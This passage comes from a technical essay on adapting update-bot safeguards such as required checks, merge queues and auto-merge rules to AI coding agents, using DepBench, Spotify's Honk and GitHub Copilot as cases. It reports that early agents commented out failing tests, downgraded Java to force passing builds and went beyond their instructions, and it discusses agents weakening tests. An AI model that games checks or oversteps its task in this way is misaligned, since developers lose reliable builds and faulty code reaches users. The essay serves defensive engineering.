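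OpenAI audited only problems that the model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are flawed. The 59.4% applies even less to a project's everyday tests, which rarely depend on the name of a function that doesn't exist yet. In everyday projects, this error comes from outdated tests like ArcadeDB's.

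A wrong test blocks a bot's good update until someone looks at it. An agent may instead assume its correct repair is at fault and revise it until the outdated test passes, turning a good change into a bad one. Even if this never happens, tests that reject good work make green builds less reliable. If the tests in the earlier example also failed a fifth of all correct attempts, the share of green builds that are correct would fall from 83% to 80% with one attempt, and from 67% to 64% with unlimited retries.

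DepBench may have the same flaw. One task was to update a program to a new version of GitLab's Go library, which changed its ID numbers from the type `int` to the larger type `int64`. Codex and Copilot CLI updated part of the code but converted the numbers back to `int` in one function. Luo and colleagues count this as an incomplete migration, because the updated test required `int64` throughout. However, the library's migration guide, which they quote, allows developers either to use `int64` or to convert the numbers to `int`, so the agents' version may have worked. The four-part validation shows that the developer's repair passes, but not that every other correct repair would.

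A later audit found both kinds of error in one benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier advice to use that benchmark instead of SWE-bench Verified. Many of the tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers chose this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put it at 4.1%. Even tests designed specifically to judge code automatically have such gaps, so an ordinary project's tests probably have them too.

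### What agents can do that bots leave undone

The DepBench results also support the case for agents. The best agent completed almost half of the 203 tasks, while an update bot would have completed none, because the researchers kept only upgrades in which changing the version alone failed the updated tests. Without an agent, the pull request waits and the project stays on the old version until a developer does this work.

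Better instructions seem to help. Luo and colleagues used their analysis of the failures to write DepUpgrader, a short set of instructions, known as a skill, that an agent follows during an upgrade:

1. Confirm that the manifest and lockfile contain the new version.
2. Read the migration guide or the installed library's code, and write down what has changed and the evidence for it.
3. Search the whole project for code that uses the old functions.
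4. Update all of that code consistently, and leave the rest alone.
5. Run the build and tests again after the last edit, and search for anything that still uses the old version's functions.

With these instructions, Copilot CLI and GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks instead of 100, raising the score from 49.3% to 56.7%. Codex improved from 99 tasks to 105, a gain small enough to be chance. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same 203 tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. But the instructions are easy to add, and they address the most common failure by making the agent search for code it might have missed.

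Agents don't always read the documentation unless told to. In the original runs, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 consulted documentation, release notes or migration guides in only 18 of 203 tasks, although it had the best score. Codex did so in 97. Agents more often examined the library's installed code and ran the tests. Code and tests can be enough when a function has disappeared, because the error message includes its name. They work less well for a change in behaviour such as Gremlin's, which the release's upgrade guide explained with an example.

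Reading the release notes could also help an agent find a false pass that a bot would merge. In the earlier payment example, the shop's tests used a fake library and missed the change from "ok" to "succeeded". An agent that had read the notes could search for "ok", find the outdated check in the checkout code, and correct both the code and the fake.

Agents also write tests more often than people do. Watanabe and colleagues classified samples of merged pull requests and found that 18.8% of those made with Claude Code added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the human-written ones. One Claude Code pull request raised a project's test coverage from 70% to 94%, and many combined tests with a new feature, a bug fix or a reorganisation of the code. If these tests are good, they help check every later update, including those from bots.

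An agent's tests can repeat its own mistakes. Suppose the payment library now returns "succeeded" when the money has arrived and "pending" when the customer's bank still has to confirm. An agent misreads the notes and takes both to mean that the customer has paid. It changes the checkout code to match, makes the fake library return "pending", and writes a test that requires the order to be marked as paid. The build passes, and the shop starts sending out goods before the money has arrived.

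A team could check the agent's tests the way Luo and colleagues checked theirs, by running them on the upgraded project without the agent's repair. Any test that still passes doesn't detect the problem the repair is meant to solve. But this check wouldn't catch the mistake with "pending". The old checkout code accepts only "ok", so the new test would fail without the repair and pass with it. To find the error, someone would have to compare the fake library with the real one, or use the payment company's test environment to make a purchase that the bank hasn't yet confirmed.

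## Which safeguards built for update bots work for AI agents?

Merge queues, gradual releases and reverts do roughly the same job whoever wrote the code, so teams can keep them for agents with small adjustments. Delays and rules based on version numbers mostly stop working. They rely on publishers numbering their public releases and on strangers installing and inspecting them. An agent's change to a private project has neither a version number nor outside users. Required checks and limits on files can still work, but the team has to stop the agent from changing the checks.

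| Safeguard | Assumption behind it | Does it hold for an agent? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on files | A routine change needs only the manifest and lockfile | No, the agent edits code and often tests | A list of files that need a person's approval |
| Rules by update type | The version number indicates the risk | No, there is no version number | Rules based on the files and services affected |
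| Delay | Outsiders examine the release in the meantime | Only for libraries the agent adds | A minimum release age in the package manager |
| Grouping | Someone can split a failing group | Often not, because the edits overlap | One task per pull request |
| Volume limits | Waiting costs little | Partly, since a waiting feature has no newer release to replace it | A limit based on how much people can review |
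| Required checks | The author can't influence the checks | Not by default | Checks that run outside the agent's control |
| Merge queue | Tests reveal conflicts between changes | Yes, as well as for a bot | More build capacity |
| Gradual release | Early results predict later ones | Yes in one service, less so across many | Monitoring of each project separately |
| Revert | The change comes out cleanly | Less often | Small pull requests |

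### Spotify's fleet system, before and after agents

Spotify has used the same system for changes written by update bots and by AI agents. Its engineers began investing in the system in 2021, when a new release of the company's backend framework took about 200 days to reach 70% of its services. An engineer writes a script, and a tool called Fleetshift runs it on anywhere from a few repositories to thousands and opens a pull request in each. The script's author, rather than the repository's owner, decides whether those pull requests can merge automatically. According to Spotify, Fleetshift opened more than 270,000 pull requests in 2022. Automation merged 77% of them and people merged 11%.

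Spotify merged a change automatically only if it passed all the repository's tests, and only during the owning team's working hours. It also limited the rate of merges and set extra conditions for its most critical repositories. Teams could opt a repository out by giving a written reason, but they did so for only about 50 of the thousands of repositories. After each merge, a service called Firewatch looked for failed deployments and alerted the script's author if too many followed the same automated change. Singer lists merging in working hours among the responses to the failed upgrade of 2026, so the original rule may not have covered every kind of automated change by then.

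Scripts worked well for simple edits but struggled with unusual code. Spotify's script for updating Java dependencies grew to more than 20,000 lines as engineers added special cases. The company began testing coding agents in February 2025, according to *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). Instead of writing a script, an engineer now describes the change in a prompt, and an agent called Honk writes the code for each repository. The steps for choosing repositories and for opening, reviewing and merging pull requests stayed the same.

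By November 2025, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests. By the following March, they were merging 1,000 every ten days, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers. With agents in the system, Spotify recently migrated its backend services to a new version of Java in three days.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes three kinds of failure. The agent may produce no pull request, which is a minor nuisance, or one that fails the build, which wastes an engineer's time. Spotify considers the third kind, a pull request that passes the build but is wrong, the most serious because reviewers struggle to spot one wrong change among thousands. Spotify blames weak tests, agents that can't work out how to run the build, and agents that make changes nobody asked for. At the QCon talk, the engineers added that early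 agents had commented out failing tests or switched to an older version of Java to get a passing build.

Spotify responded by adding more checks before the pull request opens. Programs called verifiers format, build and test the code. The agent can run them but can't see how they work, and if one fails, the pull request doesn't open. A second language model, the "judge", then compared the agent's changes with the original prompt. It rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the agent corrected itself in half of those cases. Spotify hadn't tested how accurate the judge was. The company later removed the judge because it blocked valid changes, and found that telling newer models in the prompt to verify their work was enough.

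This evidence shows that one system can handle changes from both scripts and agents, but it gives much less support to merging the agents' changes automatically. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million merged maintenance pull requests, the vast majority without a person involved, but that total includes years of changes written by scripts. Spotify hasn't published the share of Honk's pull requests that merge automatically, or how many cause problems later. In March 2026 its engineers called review the new bottleneck and described auto-merging documentation changes as a possibility, which suggests that people were still reviewing most of the agent's code.

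A data team had to move about 1,800 data pipelines to new versions of two datasets, and used Honk for some of them. Most of the repositories had no tests that ran during the build, so the agent couldn't check its own work. The teams that owned the pipelines tested the changes by hand before merging 240 pull requests, according to a later post in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series. The agent's instructions were to leave the code alone and add a comment linking to the migration guide if a change required a judgement about how a team used the data.

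### Keeping the agent away from its own checks

A team can limit a bot's automatic merges to pull requests that change only the manifest and lockfile. An agent that repairs code has to change other files, so the team must instead list the files that need a person's approval. For the shop in the earlier examples, the list might include the workflow files, the deployment settings, the payment code and the existing checkout tests. The agent could still propose changes to these files, but they wouldn't merge automatically.

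Existing tests are the awkward safeguard on this list because, as DepBench found, an upgrade often gives developers a good reason to change them. A team can run both the main branch's tests and the agent's edited version on the agent's code. If a test from the main branch fails, a person decides whether its expected result should have changed. This catches an agent that deletes or weakens a test to hide a failure, but not a wrong repair that still passes an outdated test.

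The checks should also run somewhere the agent can't reach. Honk pushes its branch to GitHub, a separate service starts the build, and the pull request opens only after the build has passed. Changing the Java version on its own machine won't help an agent fake that result, but it can still change the version in the project's configuration, so the list of protected files matters too. A passing build is weaker evidence after retries, so the team should also log how many builds each change needed.

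### Rules without a version number

Many projects auto-merge patch updates and hold back major ones. An agent's change has no version number, and the agent's own label is a poor substitute, because a pull request titled "small refactoring" may change how a shop calculates tax.

Some projects already seem to sort agents' changes by type. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that merging without review was rare, with a rate near zero in the median project. Among projects that did it, 69% of agents' test changes merged without review, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For pull requests written by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%.

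These projects probably consider tests low-risk because customers never run them. That is reasonable for new tests, but weakening an existing test makes every later passing build less reliable, including builds for the update bot. Edits to existing tests therefore deserve more attention than these figures suggest they get. A rule should therefore depend on facts a program can verify, such as which folders changed, whether any test was removed, and which service will run the code.

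### Waiting for nobody

Waiting three days before merging a dependency update gives scanners and other users time to find problems in the public release. If an agent's pull request waits in a private repository, nobody outside the company will see it. A colleague might happen to read it, but requesting a review is more reliable.

A delay still makes sense for libraries an agent adds to a project, but the team has to set it in the package manager because Dependabot's cooldown doesn't cover them.

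Agents also choose versions that are too old. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that 2.46% of agents' dependency changes introduced a version with a publicly known vulnerability, a higher rate than people's. Fixing the vulnerability required a major upgrade in 36.8% of the agents' cases, versus 12.9% of the people's. Waiting doesn't prevent this, so a project needs to check dependencies against a database of advisories. GitHub's coding agent does this by default for new dependencies.

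### Grouping, queues, releases and reverts

When a group of bot updates fails, a developer can split it in half and test each part. An agent's work is harder to divide. Suppose an agent upgrades an online shop's date library and payment library in one pull request, and both upgrades require edits to the checkout page. If the build fails, the developer can't simply remove one upgrade, because its edits are mixed with the other's. It's better to give the agent one upgrade per pull request and let the merge queue test the combination.

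The queue needs no modification for agents, but it slows down if more changes fail in it. In the earlier example, where each change had a 2% chance of failing, a queue of ten had an 18% chance of at least one failure. If agents' changes fail 10% of the time, that rises to 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Both failure rates are illustrative, so a team that expects many more changes should measure its own before relying on a queue.

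Gradual release also works for agents within one service, since a drop in purchases is visible whoever wrote the change. Spotify uses a related method across services, dividing repositories into groups and moving a change to the next group only after enough deployments in the earlier ones have succeeded. This works well for a library update because every repository gets the same new code. An agent may write different code in each repository, so success in the earlier groups is weaker evidence that the change will work in later ones.

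If a library update breaks one repository in ten, a first group of 50 repositories has a 99.5% chance of revealing the problem. If an agent makes unrelated mistakes in one repository in 200, the first 50 have only a 22% chance of containing one, and finding one would do little to help the team locate the others. About five repositories in 1,000 would contain such a mistake, so the team has to monitor every repository after its own merge.

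Reverts become harder as changes get bigger. Undoing a version bump usually means restoring one line and the lockfile. An agent's change may touch a dozen files, and if colleagues have since built on them, the revert will conflict with their work. Small pull requests also make reverts easier. The team has to tell the agent why they reverted its change, or the agent may repeat the mistake in its next attempt.

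### Calling an agent only when the bot gets stuck

A project can avoid much of this risk by leaving routine updates to the bot. Since April 2026, users with the right plan have been able to assign a Dependabot alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026), the agent studies the advisory and the project's code, opens a draft pull request and tries to fix any tests that the update breaks. If a package contains malware and no fixed release exists, the agent can return the project to the package's last safe version. Users can assign several agents to one alert and compare their drafts. GitHub recommends Dependabot for the version change and an agent for the code changes, and it warns users to review the agent's work.

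GitLab's *Agentic breaking change resolution* describes an agent that can start automatically when the build fails on a security-related version change that GitLab's own automation proposed. The agent reads the changelog, finds where the project uses the library, commits a repair to the same branch and runs the build again. Elastic's *CI/CD pipelines with agentic AI* describes a similar agent that repairs failing dependency updates in a large shared repository.

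With this arrangement, most updates are still simple version changes that anyone can check. Its weakness is that the agent is never triggered when the tests miss a problem. In the earlier payment example, the tests pass, so the bot's update merges and no agent reads the release notes.

An alternative is to predict, before the build runs, which updates will need repair. Fan, Yin and Chen (2026), in *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, tested this on 497 pull requests, of which 72 had needed substantial changes to keep the project compatible. Their program ranked the pull requests using only their titles and simple flags, such as whether a bot had opened them. They tested it only on repositories that weren't in its training data.

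| Pull requests sent to an agent | Agent calls | Updates needing repair among them | Calls per repair found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 497 | 72 | 6.90 |
| A random 20% | 99 | 14.4 on average | 6.90 |
| The top-ranked 20% | 99 | 37 | 2.68 |

The ranking made each call more than twice as productive, but it missed 35 of the 72 updates that needed work. A version that also used later commit messages and other history missed 25, but it had an unfair advantage because a message such as "fix tests" is written only after a developer has found the problem.

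Fan and colleagues also had a language model read 60 of the pull requests and judge whether each needed repair. It identified only five of the 12 that did. Four of those five were among the 20 that the program had ranked as most likely to need repair, so running the model on just those 20 would have cut the number of calls by two thirds and missed one of the five. They didn't test whether a model could write the repairs.

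The savings may differ in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues searched for pull requests with words such as "fix" and "rollback", so updates that need repair are probably rarer in practice than in their sample. One person assigned all the labels, and the researchers didn't compare their program with waiting for a failed build, which requires nothing extra in a project that already tests its updates. The ranking is therefore most useful for finding updates that might pass the build but still need work. The researchers stress that a low rank means only that a project can skip the repair agent, not that the update is safe to merge.

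### What GitHub allows its own agent to do

GitHub gives its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, fewer rights than projects often give an update bot. Only people with write access can start it, and it can push to just one branch. According to GitHub, it can't mark its own draft pull requests as ready for review, approve them or merge them. The project's branch protections and required checks also apply to its work.

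GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a project requires approvals, the person who assigned the task to Copilot can't provide one, so another reviewer has to approve the pull request. This prevents developers from using the agent to get around the rule against approving their own work. By contrast, GitHub publishes a sample workflow that approves Dependabot's pull requests with no person involved.

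Even the tests don't run by default until someone with write access clicks a button, since a workflow may have access to passwords or permission to change the repository. GitHub advises them to check changes to workflow files especially carefully. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Removing it speeds up the agent's work but may give unreviewed code access to the project's secrets.

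GitHub relaxed another limit in September 2026. Copilot code review, a separate feature from the coding agent, can now give approvals that count toward the number a pull request requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says the feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. The announcement doesn't say whether Copilot can approve code that Copilot wrote. A team that wants an independent opinion should prevent this, because a similar model may misread the same release notes in the same way.

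The limits on the agent also leave a possible gap in projects that auto-merge bot updates. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), a developer can comment on an existing pull request to ask Copilot to fix the failing tests, and Copilot pushes its fix to the same branch. If Dependabot opened the pull request and auto-merge is already on, Copilot's code could merge under a rule the team wrote for version changes. The default approval step for workflows would normally prevent this, because the required checks can't pass until a person lets them run. A project that has removed this step should turn auto-merge off whenever anyone other than the bot adds a commit.

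### Twice as many pull requests

Update bots showed that large numbers of pull requests can wear down reviewers, and AI coding tools can have the same effect across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

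The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of that increase. The researchers' main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
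| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the company could do without human review, since someone has to notice a fault before reverting it. The revert rate also misses code that works but is hard to maintain. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because approvals had become easier to get.

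The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Of every 100 earlier pull requests, about 39 received a written comment and 61 didn't. At the later rates, about 65 of 310 pull requests would receive a comment and 245 wouldn't. So people commented on more pull requests, but the number they didn't comment on roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer still wrote comments on only about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

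These figures fit several explanations. Many human comments may never have prevented the kind of fault that leads to a revert, or the AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead. The damage may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. He and colleagues can't separate these possibilities. They also found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, so reviewers weren't just approving AI's work without scrutiny.

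Comments have also declined at other organisations and on code that AI didn't write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen on every type of pull request. The rate for changes AI didn't write fell to about the same level as the rate for AI's changes.

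Dependabot's limit of five open pull requests mainly reduces noise, and a newer release may make a waiting update unnecessary. A limit on agents instead protects reviewers' time, so it should depend on how many changes they can read properly. If four reviewers can each read five changes a week, a limit of 20 a week is reasonable for changes that need human review. Changes that don't need it can have a separate limit based on build capacity.

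### Do agents need stricter conditions than bots?

People who would apply the same conditions to both can cite the performance of agents' code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents with pull requests written by people. Projects reverted 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people. Overall, agents' code was also less likely than people's to contain certain warning signs of security problems, such as a password written directly into the code. Because results differed between agents, a single strict rule for all of them would hold back the good ones too.

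On this view, a merge rule should consider the change and the evidence for it, regardless of author. If the tests are thorough and a team can undo a mistake in ten minutes, human approval adds delay and often little else, as the approval of bot updates without reading them suggests. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes letting an AI system merge Dependabot's pull requests overnight, after the company had standardised its grouping, cooldowns and handling of major updates. This example is better evidence for automatically merging bot updates than for automatically merging code written by an agent.

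The case for stricter conditions is that agents' good record comes largely from projects where people chose the tasks and reviewed the results, and it could change without a reviewer. An agent can also weaken the tests that the case for looser conditions depends on. A quick revert helps only if somebody notices the fault quickly. If a faulty change makes a shop send out goods before customers have paid, reverting the code won't bring the goods back.

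The stricter position is more convincing for code that an agent has written, at least until a team has evidence from its own project. But if an agent changes only a version number, a program can check that change as easily as a bot's, so the team can apply the same rule it uses for Dependabot.

For other changes, a team can start by requiring a person's approval and recording which changes would have merged automatically. If the team carefully reviews 300 of those and finds no faults, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, because a 1% fault rate would produce 300 good changes in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). At the pace Spotify reported in March 2026, its agent produces 300 merged changes in three days, although reviewing them properly would take much longer. A project with two agent changes a week would need almost three years to reach 300 and would probably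 have switched to a different model by then, so it has good reason to keep requiring a person's approval.
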